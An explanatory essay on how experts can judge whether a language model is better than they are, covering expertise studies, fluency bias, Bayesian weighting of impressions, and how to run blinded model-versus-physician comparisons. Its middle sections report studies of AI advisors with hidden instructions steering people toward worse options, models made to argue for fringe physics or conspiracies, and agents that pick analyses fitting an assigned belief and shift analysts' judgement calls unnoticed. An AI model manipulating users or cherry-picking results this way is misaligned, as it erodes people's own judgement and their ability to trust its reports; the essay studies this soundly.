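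By 2015 Collins had less contact with the field and wanted to know how far his expertise had faded. A physicist wrote eight new questions, and Collins and three groups answered them: gravitational-wave physicists, astronomers from the same department, and social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers scored each answer from one ("does not know GW physics") to four ("knows GW physics"), so the maximum was 32.

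| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists placed Collins close to the physicists and well above everyone else. The social scientists with no connection to the field saw almost no difference between the groups. Two physicists from other specialties marked the answers later. One gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and the other groups 18 or 19, while the second gave every group between 17 and 19. There were very few markers, but the results suggest that the ability to judge answers is about as specialised as the ability to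 give them. A cardiologist impressed by a model's answers about dermatology may be judging them more as those two physicists did than as the specialists did.

Collins gave himself 28 and the real physicists only 23, partly because of a question about why a future detector should go underground. He thought his answer was right and theirs was wrong. After many inquiries, he learned that his answer had been correct a decade earlier, but physicists had since changed their minds. An expert can likewise mark down a better model when its correct answer contradicts something the expert learned years ago. The marking scale also could not record superiority, because the highest mark was "knows GW physics".

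In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) propose the "strong interactional hypothesis" that, in principle, someone who has mastered only the language of a field can do as well as a full practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. They didn't really believe it when they began testing it on blind people in 2007, and they were surprised that the limit they expected did not appear.

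The hypothesis is about people who learn a language by living among its speakers. Collins has long argued that computers cannot do that, so the hypothesis may well not hold for language models. If it did, a conversation could never show whether a model can do an expert's work. The difference between talking about the work and doing it matters more in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a written proof is the work itself, so a model that writes a correct new one has contributed. In medicine, a model could talk perfectly about examining a patient without being able to do it. Collins also argues that interactional expertise is enough to make reasonable technical judgements, as managers and peer reviewers do.

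Language models can sound like specialists even when their answers would embarrass a specialist. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-5.1, each given ten fringe physics papers and instructed to treat them as authoritative. Two physics professors marked answers from these and from the standard GPT-5.1 out of ten for correctness. When asked whether a closed formula exists for the fine structure constant, a basic number in atomic physics, the standard model answered that no valid one does and got 7 and 8. A fringe version offered several formulas and got 0 from both professors.

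The professors told the two apart easily, which supports the view that experts can recognize fluent nonsense in their own specialty. However, they had helped choose the fringe papers and already knew the answers to the questions. Collins and colleagues plausibly claim that non-specialists would find the fringe answers convincing, but they did not test this.

In another trial, they asked several models to write up the discovery of a neutron star circling a black hole with 1,000 times the mass of the sun. The neutron star was about four times heavier than physics allows, and only one or two models flagged this. None flagged that existing detectors could not have identified a black hole of that mass. The models wrote what the user asked for, and a reader without the specialist's background would have had no reason to doubt it.

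### When can experts trust their impressions?

An expert may feel that a model's answer is good before they can say why. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when such feelings can be trusted. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied its successes, for example among fire commanders. The two psychologists expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

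Some nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that these nurses could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. An early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and he was repeatedly right. He was infecting them himself, because he checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue and didn't wash his hands.

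Kahneman and Klein also describe "fractionated" expertise, in which a professional is skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. Similarly, a physician with thirty years' practice at diagnosis can have only a few months' practice at judging a language model. Experience with people may even mislead the physician, because a colleague who explains a case clearly and without hesitation has usually understood it, while a language model can produce right and wrong answers with the same ease.

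A programmer can learn when to trust a model more easily than a physician can. The code runs or fails within seconds, hundreds of times a week, so the programmer can discover which kinds of request the model handles badly. A physician may never hear what happened to the patient, and most people with a minor illness recover whatever the advice, which makes bad advice look good. When the model's developer releases a replacement, both have to relearn some of the cues for when to trust it.

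Experts can't tell from their own confidence whether these conditions are met. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate. He and Klein conclude that nothing in how an intuition feels shows whether it is correct. Judging its accuracy requires looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning from it.

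### Is an answer easier to check than to produce?

One reply is that experts don't need intuition, since they can check what the model tells them. Checking is often much easier than finding the answer. It takes some effort to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Kahneman and Klein cite a creativity test that asks for a word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people find "sky" quickly, but everyone recognises it. They also report that weaker chess grandmasters could not find Fischer's or Kasparov's best ideas themselves but recognised their merit when led through the moves.

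This reply explains why some of the 2026 reports deserve more trust than others. Isaac Rajagopal could follow a proof even though he had not found its central idea. A hidden test can show that a program fails even if its user doesn't understand the code. In both cases the expert could recognise an answer better than their own, which seemed impossible at first.

But the reply holds only for some kinds of answer. If a model claims that 8,053 is prime, a single multiplication can't confirm it. The obvious check is to divide by every prime number up to 89, which takes 24 divisions. Similar claims that nothing is missing are common in professional work. A physician can look up each of the three diagnoses a model lists, but to know that the list contains everything dangerous, they need to know what else could cause the symptoms, which is what the model was supposed to tell them.

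Other answers can't be checked in time, or at all. Advice to operate rather than wait may be wise even if the patient dies, and nobody can see what would have happened if the surgeon had waited. An expert can confirm the facts in such advice, but deciding whether the model weighed them well takes the same judgement as giving the advice.

Some checks take more work than the answer is worth, as Pixton found with his four-step proof. The checker can also be wrong, as Collins was about underground detectors.

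People also skip checks that would take seconds. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. About half the students at the most selective American universities gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. The wrong answer came to mind immediately and seemed complete, and a model's answer also arrives immediately, usually with an explanation.

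An expert who checks a model's answer and finds it correct learns only that the model got one question right. A weaker model or a much weaker colleague might have done the same. To conclude that the model is better than they are, the expert also needs to know whether they would have found the answer themselves and how often the model fails on similar questions.

### What makes an answer seem expert?

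When people can't check an answer, or checking is too much trouble, they judge it by other signs. Collins and colleagues observe that the public expects experts to be fluent and often mistakes fluency for expertise because it has few better indicators. A model can give a longer, better organised and more confident answer, explain it, and agree with the user without being any more accurate.

The classic demonstration dates from 1973, when the medical educators Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture as "Dr. Myron L. Fox" on mathematical game theory in physician education. They coached him to be lively and warm and to fill the talk with invented words, contradictions and non sequiturs. Three groups totalling 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, saw the lecture live or on video and rated it mostly favourably in questionnaires. They were professionals,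 but game theory was not their subject, and the study did not compare the lecture with a sound one on the same topic.

A 2014 replication by Peer and Babad, using the original film, changed the interpretation. Students again enjoyed the lecture, but they did not believe they had learned anything from it. So a good performance may raise people's opinion of a speaker without convincing them that they now understand the subject. An expert who says a model impressed them may likewise be reporting enjoyment, so it's worth asking what they learned from it.

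In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues tested how the length of explanations affects trust in language models. Participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and estimated how likely each was to be correct. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. The experimenters then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered their confidence, and participants judged the answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal estimate of its certainty.

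The participants were lay people, and the models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old. A specialist might see that the extra paragraphs contain nothing new, but on a question outside their knowledge, they could judge the answer little better than the participants could.

Length also matters when people choose between two answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users ask a question, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking by estimating a strength for each model. In August 2024 its operators added terms for style, so that the chance that model A beats model B became

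P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × d))

where a and b are the models' strengths, d is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and g is the influence of that difference on voters. If two models are equally strong and the style term g × d is 0.25, an invented value, A wins 56% of the votes for its style alone. The operators found that length had the largest influence, well ahead of headings, lists and bold type. After the correction, some small models with long, tidy answers fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, rose.

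The correction is imperfect because a longer answer sometimes wins by including something useful, and the formula then removes quality along with style. The voters are members of the public whose expertise nobody checks, and most questions have no ground truth. Blinded comparisons with experts can control for style more directly by fixing the length and format of answers in advance.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans that tested whether a model's persuasive power favours the truth. A model could also argue people into false beliefs. When a physician changes their mind after a long exchange with a model, the change therefore shows only that the argument was persuasive.

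The effect of agreement with the user is harder to notice. Kahneman and Klein note that confidence often depends on whether pieces of information fit together rather than on how good each piece is. They warn that weak, repetitive evidence tends to make people overconfident. When a model restates a physician's own view in better prose, the physician has two statements that agree but no more evidence than before.

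*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) is the most direct test of how wrong answers affect people. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong. In some conditions of the later experiments, participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth experiment, the model's advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

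| Study | Participants | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 812 in both conditions | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 843 in both conditions | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no money at stake | 853 in both conditions | 35% | 1% |
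| 4, money at stake | | 39% | 7% |

Across the studies that scored correctness with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. Some people who would have been right must therefore have given up their own answer for the model's, so the wrong answers did not replace only "I don't know." In the second study, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, on a 100-point scale.

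Payment helped a little. In the second study, people with money at stake consulted the model on 4.9 of the six questions rather than 5.4, and were right 17% of the time instead of 10%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of the payments on people's willingness to decline, but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three studies that tested it. People with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

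These participants were lay people recruited online, and the advice was wrong by design, so the results don't show how often people make mistakes when they use a model that is usually right. The results also don't isolate the effect of fluency, because every participant who used the model saw its normal answers. A clumsy or one-word answer might have had the same effect. Marcoccia and colleagues list trust, fluency and the lower effort of committing to an answer as possible explanations, but don't choose between them.

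None of the experiments with language models in this group tested specialists on questions from their own field. Specialists would surely reject more bad answers there, as the two physics professors did, but there is little reason to think they are immune. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues from the psychological evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. Kahneman and Klein give an example from experts' own field. Experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes for experiments by intuition and failed to apply rules they certainly knew.

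### How much should an impression count?

An expert's impression is still some evidence, and we can weigh it with Bayes' rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before reading an expert's report, someone assigns a probability of 0.3 to the model being better than the expert at a kind of task, which is odds of 3 to 7. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the model is better than if it isn't.

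Suppose an expert feels outclassed after 80% of conversations with a model that really is better and 40% of conversations with one that isn't, because a fluent answer can impress in either case. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a report of feeling outclassed doubles the odds that the model is better, from 3:7 to 6:7. The probability is now 6/13, or about 0.46, and the reader should still think it slightly more likely that the model is not better.

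Suppose instead that the model produces a result the expert had tried and failed to get, and someone confirms it independently. If a better model does this on half of such problems and a model that isn't better does it on 5%, perhaps because it happens to recall a useful paper, the ratio is 10. The odds become 30 to 7, and the probability rises to 30/37, or about 0.81.

The expert's impression is weaker evidence when models are more fluent. If developers improve the writing until a model that isn't better than the expert impresses them 80% of the time, and one that is better does so 90% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. The impression then raises the probability only from 0.3 to about 0.33. The checked result keeps its ratio of 10, because better writing doesn't correct the errors in a proof.

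Colleagues' impressions can be combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios only if the impressions are independent of one another, given whether the model is better. Ten such impressions, each with a ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 1,024 and bring the probability above 0.99. If all ten colleagues are reacting to the same polished style, Goldman's point about followers applies, and the last nine impressions may add almost nothing.

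Selective publication weakens the evidence from even a checked result. Suppose that 20 experts each give the model one hard problem and that only successes are published. If the model is better, at least one success is almost certain. If it isn't, each expert still has a 5% chance of success, so the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. A reader who learns only that there was at least one success should therefore use a likelihood ratio of about 1/0.64, or 1.6, instead of 10, which raises the probability that the model is better to about 0.40. With 100 experts, a success is nearly certain either way, so the ratio is barely above 1 and the probability stays at about 0.30.

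Counting the unreported failures could even reverse the conclusion. If exactly one of the 20 experts had succeeded, that result would be about 20,000 times more probable for a model that isn't better than for one that is, because a better model should have solved around ten of the problems. A reader can do this calculation only if a report gives the numbers of successes and failures, and even Gowers's careful account does not give them.

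## Do experts notice how much a model shapes their work?

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference the same task from their field. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that tries to work out from data whether one thing causes another. Each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to roll it out or discontinue it.

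According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that in such work the agent writes the code and the expert makes the decisions that matter. To test this, the researchers built the task around decisions that each had two defensible options. For every analyst and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent made the best honest case it could for its option. It had instructions not to distort the data and to change its position if the evidence went against it, according to the Romanian news report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* (Mediafax).

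### Four decisions and a coin

Four of the decisions concerned the analysis, and any of them could reverse the result. If the programme advises farms to buy more fertiliser, it may raise the yield per hectare but lower the yield per dollar spent. If it helps many small farms but not the few largest, it looks better when every farm counts equally than when farms are weighted by output. And if a third of the member farms enrol and the programme raises their yields by 6%, the average gain across all members is 2%, assuming the farms are equal in size.

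The choice of comparison method is the least obvious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that yields rose from 5.0 to 5.5 tonnes per hectare on the enrolled farms and from 5.2 to 5.4 on the others. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second increase from the first, which gives an estimated programme effect of 0.3 tonnes per hectare, or 6% of the enrolled farms' starting yield. Comparing only the final yields, 5.5 and 5.4, gives an estimate of about 2% before any adjustment for other differences between the farms.

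Both methods rest on an assumption about what would have happened without the programme. If the enrolled farms started low because of one bad season, they would have recovered anyway, and difference-in-differences wrongly counts that recovery as a benefit of the programme. If they have poorer soil that the records don't capture, comparing levels understates the programme's benefit. According to Obozrevatel's Russian-language news report *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, the cooperative's threshold for a worthwhile gain was 3–4%, so in this example the programme meets the threshold by only one of the two methods.

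The same report gives the share of analysts who chose the agent's option on each decision.

| Decision | The two options | Chose the option the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | By production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | 82% |
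| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms only | 81% |

The average is 86%. If the agent had no influence, the average would have been about 50%, even if all the analysts had shared a strong preference. Suppose all 50 would have measured yield per hectare whatever the agent said. The coin flips would have assigned about 25 of them an agent that favoured yield per hectare, and only those 25 would have matched their agent, by chance.

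Herdagdelen and colleagues express the same result as an effect of 72 percentage points. Analysts chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when it favoured the alternative. You'd expect these figures if the agent had determined 72% of the decisions and the analysts had made the other 28% independently, agreeing with the agent by chance in half of those.

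Both options were sound, so an analyst with no view of their own might reasonably take the agent's suggestion. But some analysts had already chosen an option before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it favoured theirs. The 6% gives a rough idea of how often people in this task changed their minds anyway, so most of the switching came from the agent's disagreement. However, these analysts may not have been firmly convinced of a choice they made early in the analysis.

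### Why following the agent doesn't show that it knows more

Suppose two of these analysts have the same data and use the same model. The agent persuades one to switch from difference-in-differences to comparing levels, and persuades the other to make the opposite switch. Each could sincerely report afterwards that the model had raised a consideration they had missed and had improved their method. But if one method is better, one of the analysts abandoned it, and if the methods are equally good, neither analyst gained anything by switching.

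In several of the expert reports of 2026, the expert proposes one thing, the model argues for another, and the expert comes round. The experiment shows that a model can produce this experience even when the option it defends was chosen by a coin flip. So an expert's report that a model changed their mind on a matter of judgement is good evidence that the model influenced them, but weak evidence that it is their superior. Evidence of superiority would have to come from decisions with a ground truth, where someone can count how often the switch was an improvement.

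The result doesn't show that the analysts were wrong, either. Research on overreliance usually counts how often people accept bad advice or reject good advice, but researchers can't do that when both options are defensible. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that an analyst who follows a persuasive and methodologically sound argument has not necessarily given up their independence. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were convinced or just went along.

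Even if the experts were convinced, most had probably heard the best case for only one side. Experts often form a position as they work rather than starting with a settled one. If the agent argues well for one option then, they may adopt its assumptions without thinking much about the alternative. A forceful senior colleague might have the same effect. But different colleagues' leanings may offset each other, whereas every copy of a model may lean the same way.

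In the experiment, a coin flip decided which way each agent leaned, so roughly half leaned in each direction. In ordinary work, nothing balances the leans this way. If a hundred research teams consult the same model and it tends to recommend difference-in-differences, their studies may agree partly for that reason.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* tested how people respond to an agent's lean, while *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) examined how the lean affects the agent's own analysis. The researchers assigned agents opposing prior beliefs and gave them the same data and question, in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents reported different and often opposite conclusions. After exploring several analyses, they tended to select a final one that fitted their assigned belief. An expert who sees only that final analysis may find no errors in it and never learn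 that another reasonable analysis gave the opposite answer.

Statisticians have a partial remedy called multiverse analysis, which shows how results vary across the defensible choices of method. Four decisions with two options each allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If the farm programme passes the threshold in 15 of them, the agent's choices hardly affect the recommendation. If it passes in only eight, whoever chose the method determined the recommendation.

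### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favoured rolling the programme out or discontinuing it. The agent had much less influence on this recommendation. When it favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the programme.

This difference may be due to chance. In the main model, which adjusts for some of the participants' characteristics, the effect is 17 points with a p-value of 0.069. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent had no influence, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. TecnoAndroid reports that the unadjusted analysis gives 0.037, which is below that threshold. Both tests are one-sided, so they count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. Two-sided tests would roughly double both values, putting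 them above 0.05.

By this stage, the analysts had an estimate of the programme's effect and a threshold to compare it with, so the agent's opinion mattered less. The researchers also tested whether an agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but with a p-value of 0.110, it could easily be due to chance too.

However, the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis that they had not registered in advance, Herdagdelen and colleagues tried to predict each recommendation from the agent's leans on those decisions alone. They were right for 82% of the analysts who recommended either rollout or discontinuation, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. The 82% is a rough figure because there were at most 50 recommendations to predict, but it suggests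 that the agent influenced the recommendations mainly through the choice of measure and method, well before anyone discussed what the cooperative should do.

### How the analysts explained their decisions

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

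The second figure is easy to overinterpret. A statistician who has to justify a method normally gives reasons for it without saying who suggested it, just as a physician explains a prescription without naming the colleague who recommended the drug. Leaving out the agent doesn't mean denying its influence, but anyone who reads these explanations to find out who made the decisions will get the wrong impression.

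Of the analysts who answered the questionnaire, 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. They may have been right in one sense, because the agent's advice had its weakest direct effect on the recommendation. An analyst could correctly remember comparing the estimate with the threshold and deciding freely, but forget how the estimate came to be 6% rather than 2%.

Obozrevatel reports that the agent influenced analysts who felt they owned the result about as much as it influenced those who said it had taken the lead. This suggests that analysts couldn't sense its influence. Those who followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as the rest, so confidence didn't indicate how much the agent had influenced someone.

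In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. He is more worried about analyses in which the code and calculations are correct but the author has barely considered the choices behind them. He suggests giving the AI agent standing instructions to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

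### How far the result carries

The researchers strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their effect. In everyday use, a model may present both options evenly or have only a slight preference, and its influence could be much weaker. The influence also depends on how clear the task is and how strong a view the specialist already has. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how often analysts defer to Claude Code in ordinary work. The programme was also fictional, and an analyst whose reputation or budget depended on the answer might have argued more.

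Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without an agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used one. Six of the 11 (55%) made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 (6%) who had an agent. It is unclear how much of the difference the agent caused, because the analysts chose their own group and those who worked without AI had less experience on average. They might have been slower and made more errors even with an agent. Claude Code quite possibly prevented real mistakes while also settling most of the matters of judgement.

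### Misjudging help, speed and fairness

The analysts' task had no wrong options, but Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues gave 233 people a choice with one best option and three worse ones. Their study appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. The participants, who were not experts, rated options for everyday decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, then consulted an AI advisor and rated them again. One advisor was neutral, another had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and a third had the same instruction along with established persuasion techniques.

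The two misaligned advisors multiplied people's odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight. Multiplying the odds by five would raise a 20% chance to about 56%. Most people still called these advisors helpful.

| Called the advisor helpful | Neutral advisor | The two misaligned advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional decisions | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

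The ratings did fall, so people noticed at least some of the difference. But in the emotional scenarios, one of the misaligned advisors scored almost the same as the neutral one.

Speed should be easier to judge than advice, because a clock can measure it. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

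These programmers used the tools of early 2025. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI now saves time. Among programmers who had taken part in the first trial, it estimated that AI cut the time by 18%, with a plausible range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, with a range from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. If AI saves the most time on those tasks, the estimates are too low.

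The programmers' error in 2025 is still relevant to the reports of 2026. They were experienced, were working on their own projects, and had finished the tasks they were asked about, yet their estimates overstated the tool's benefit by 39 percentage points. Programmers using today's models may be right that they are faster, but their own sense of speed is poor evidence of it.

An Anthropic study of negotiation found that people similarly failed to notice a disadvantage. AI agents bargained on people's behalf, and some people had a weaker model than others. Those with weaker agents got worse deals but rated them about as fair as everyone else rated theirs. They had little chance to notice, because they saw the price their own agent got but never the price a better one would have got. Similarly, someone who works with a single model can compare its work with what they expected, but they rarely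 see what another model, a colleague or they themselves would have produced from the same starting point.

### Who makes the decisions?

Records of actual work might seem to avoid the problem of self-assessment. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions held by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made most of the decisions about what to build, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to build it.

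This division of labour fits the accounts of Hotz, who praised the models' small blocks of code, and Mollick, who left hundreds of small choices to Fable. If people keep doing the planning, a model could be better than an expert at most of the work while the expert still decides what the work is for.

The farm experiment makes the boundary between planning and execution look less clear. Whether to evaluate the programme was a planning decision, and writing the code was execution. Whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar is harder to classify, because it looks like a detail of method but can determine whether the programme survives. A log also records who approved a choice more reliably than who shaped it. In the experiment, the analyst chose the agent's option 86% of the time, and the coin revealed the agent's influence. But the analyst had the final say on every decision, so a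 log could correctly attribute all of them to the analyst and miss that influence.

An expert can also influence a model's answer, which then influences the expert. Suppose a physician writes in the notes that a patient's cough is "probably viral" and the lungs are clear, then asks a model for its opinion. The model replies that a viral infection is the most likely cause, given the clear lungs. The physician may take this for a second opinion, but the model has only the physician's notes to reason from. If the physician missed a faint crackle at the base of one lung, even a perfectly impartial model would repeat the error.

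Such an echo is hard to recognise because the model usually adds something, such as a list of common viruses or advice on when the patient should return. These additions may be correct and useful, but they make the reply look like independent work when the diagnosis still depends on one examination by one person.

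## How is a blinded comparison between a model and experts run?

A blinded comparison avoids two weaknesses of a conversation: the expert reads the model's arguments before settling on an answer, and knows they come from a machine.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model is better than its physicians at treating new blood clots, such as the one in Robert Wachter's 82-year-old patient. The investigators should first write down what "better" means. If it means choosing a safe drug and dose more often, the main result is the share of acceptable choices. If it means explaining the treatment more clearly, patients are better judges than cardiologists. If the investigators collect ten scores and choose the main one afterwards, they can usually find one that favours the model and another that favours the physicians.

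Plans can also go wrong by accident. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, compared eight physicians in Poland with Doctorina, a medical chatbot whose developer ran the study. The protocol named two main outcomes: whether the first diagnosis was correct, and whether the correct diagnosis was among the top three. The reviewers' records did not contain the second, so the team re-ranked the outcomes after the fact. They disclose this, and the new primary outcome was at least in the original plan.

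### Which cases, and which experts?

The hospital could take every patient it treated for a new clot between two dates, or a random sample of them. If it asks physicians to suggest cases instead, they will remember the puzzling ones, as the anonymous doctor did in *A Plea to the Labs*. Recent, unpublished cases are best, because a published case and its solution may be in a model's training data.

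Nkansah and colleagues invented their 150 cases but chose the diagnoses according to how often they appear in Poland's national health insurance data. They left out diagnosis codes that record only a symptom, so every case had a definite diagnosis to find, which isn't true of every visit to a family doctor.

Real records don't guarantee realistic cases either. In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients from the records of 437 people in an American intensive care database, but told the models they were meeting these patients in an outpatient clinic.

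The experts should come from the specialty that normally handles such cases, and they should have their usual time and tools. Otherwise the model may win because the investigators handicapped the experts. One study compared Doctorina with five specialists and three residents. Each physician completed 30 typed consultations in a single session of about six hours, or roughly 12 minutes per case, without reference works. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for the physicians. The study doesn't show how much of that gap would remain if the physicians had been able to look things up.

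*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. Under this standard, developers who compare a model with people should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers who make no such comparison should explain why and offer another reference point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps in the reports.

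The model needs an equally exact description. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, reviewed 137 studies of medical chatbots and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the test or the number of prompts. Under their 12-item checklist, CHART, researchers should report, among other things, the exact model, how they developed the prompts, when they ran them, what they counted as a correct answer and how many independent responses they collected. The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of such guidelines, lists six journals that published the checklist simultaneously. A checklist makes faults visible but doesn't prevent them, so a study can report every item and still compare the model with tired residents.

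Investigators should also decide in advance how many times to run the model and which run counts, because the same system can answer differently the next day. In two runs of Doctorina, the first diagnoses were both right or both wrong in only 128 of the 150 cases. Nkansah and colleagues used the run with fewer technical failures for their main result, a choice that could favour their product. It made little difference here, since the lead over the physicians was 25.0 percentage points in one run and 23.7 in the other.

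### The same facts and an agreed standard

Both sides need access to the same information. The hospital could give both the complete file or, to test their judgement as well, release each fact only on request. Nkansah and colleagues took the second approach. Another language model played the patient and answered from a fixed list of facts, so Doctorina and the physicians could learn the same things if they asked the right questions.

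A small difference between the information given to the model and to the experts can be easy to miss. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, compared answers written by GPT-5.1 and by six senior British diabetes specialists to questions from fictional patients with glucose monitors. Both received the patient's description and glucose data, but the model also received two excerpts with each question from a library of guidelines, patient leaflets and sample medical conversations. This is a fair test of the whole system, including the library, but weaker evidence about whether the model itself knows more than a specialist.

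Before anyone reads an answer, the investigators establish the ground truth or, where several answers are acceptable, write a scoring guide. For the clot patients, a panel could list the acceptable drugs and doses, and the errors serious enough to fail an answer. Without this list, a judge may accept an unusual dose because the argument for it is fluent. The panel shouldn't include physicians who treated the patients or are taking part in the test, because they may write their own habits into the guide.

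A good guide for judges is hard to write. Guo and colleagues had to clarify two of their six criteria while the review was under way. Judges could also flag unsafe answers and explain why, and they left 23 comments. Fifteen of these concerned whether the patient would qualify for a GLP-1 drug, a type of diabetes medicine, under the National Health Service's weight criteria, and 13 of the 15 were about the model's answers. If the guide doesn't specify whether advice is unsafe when it suits the patient but the local health service won't pay for it, each judge will have to decide.

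### Hiding the source

An editor then removes anything that reveals whether a model or a physician wrote the answer. A model's answer may include a reference to being an AI, or use headings and bold type in only three sentences. A physician's answer may include ward abbreviations, a misspelled drug name or the name of a local clinic. The editor can correct spelling and remove formatting but must not change the advice.

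A computer should randomise the order in which judges see the answers. If the physician's answer always comes first, judges may measure the model's against it, or be more tired when they read the second. Random order spreads such effects over both sides. Including some pairs in which experts wrote both answers also helps, because judges then can't assume that every pair contains a machine's answer, and the investigators learn how often one expert beats another.

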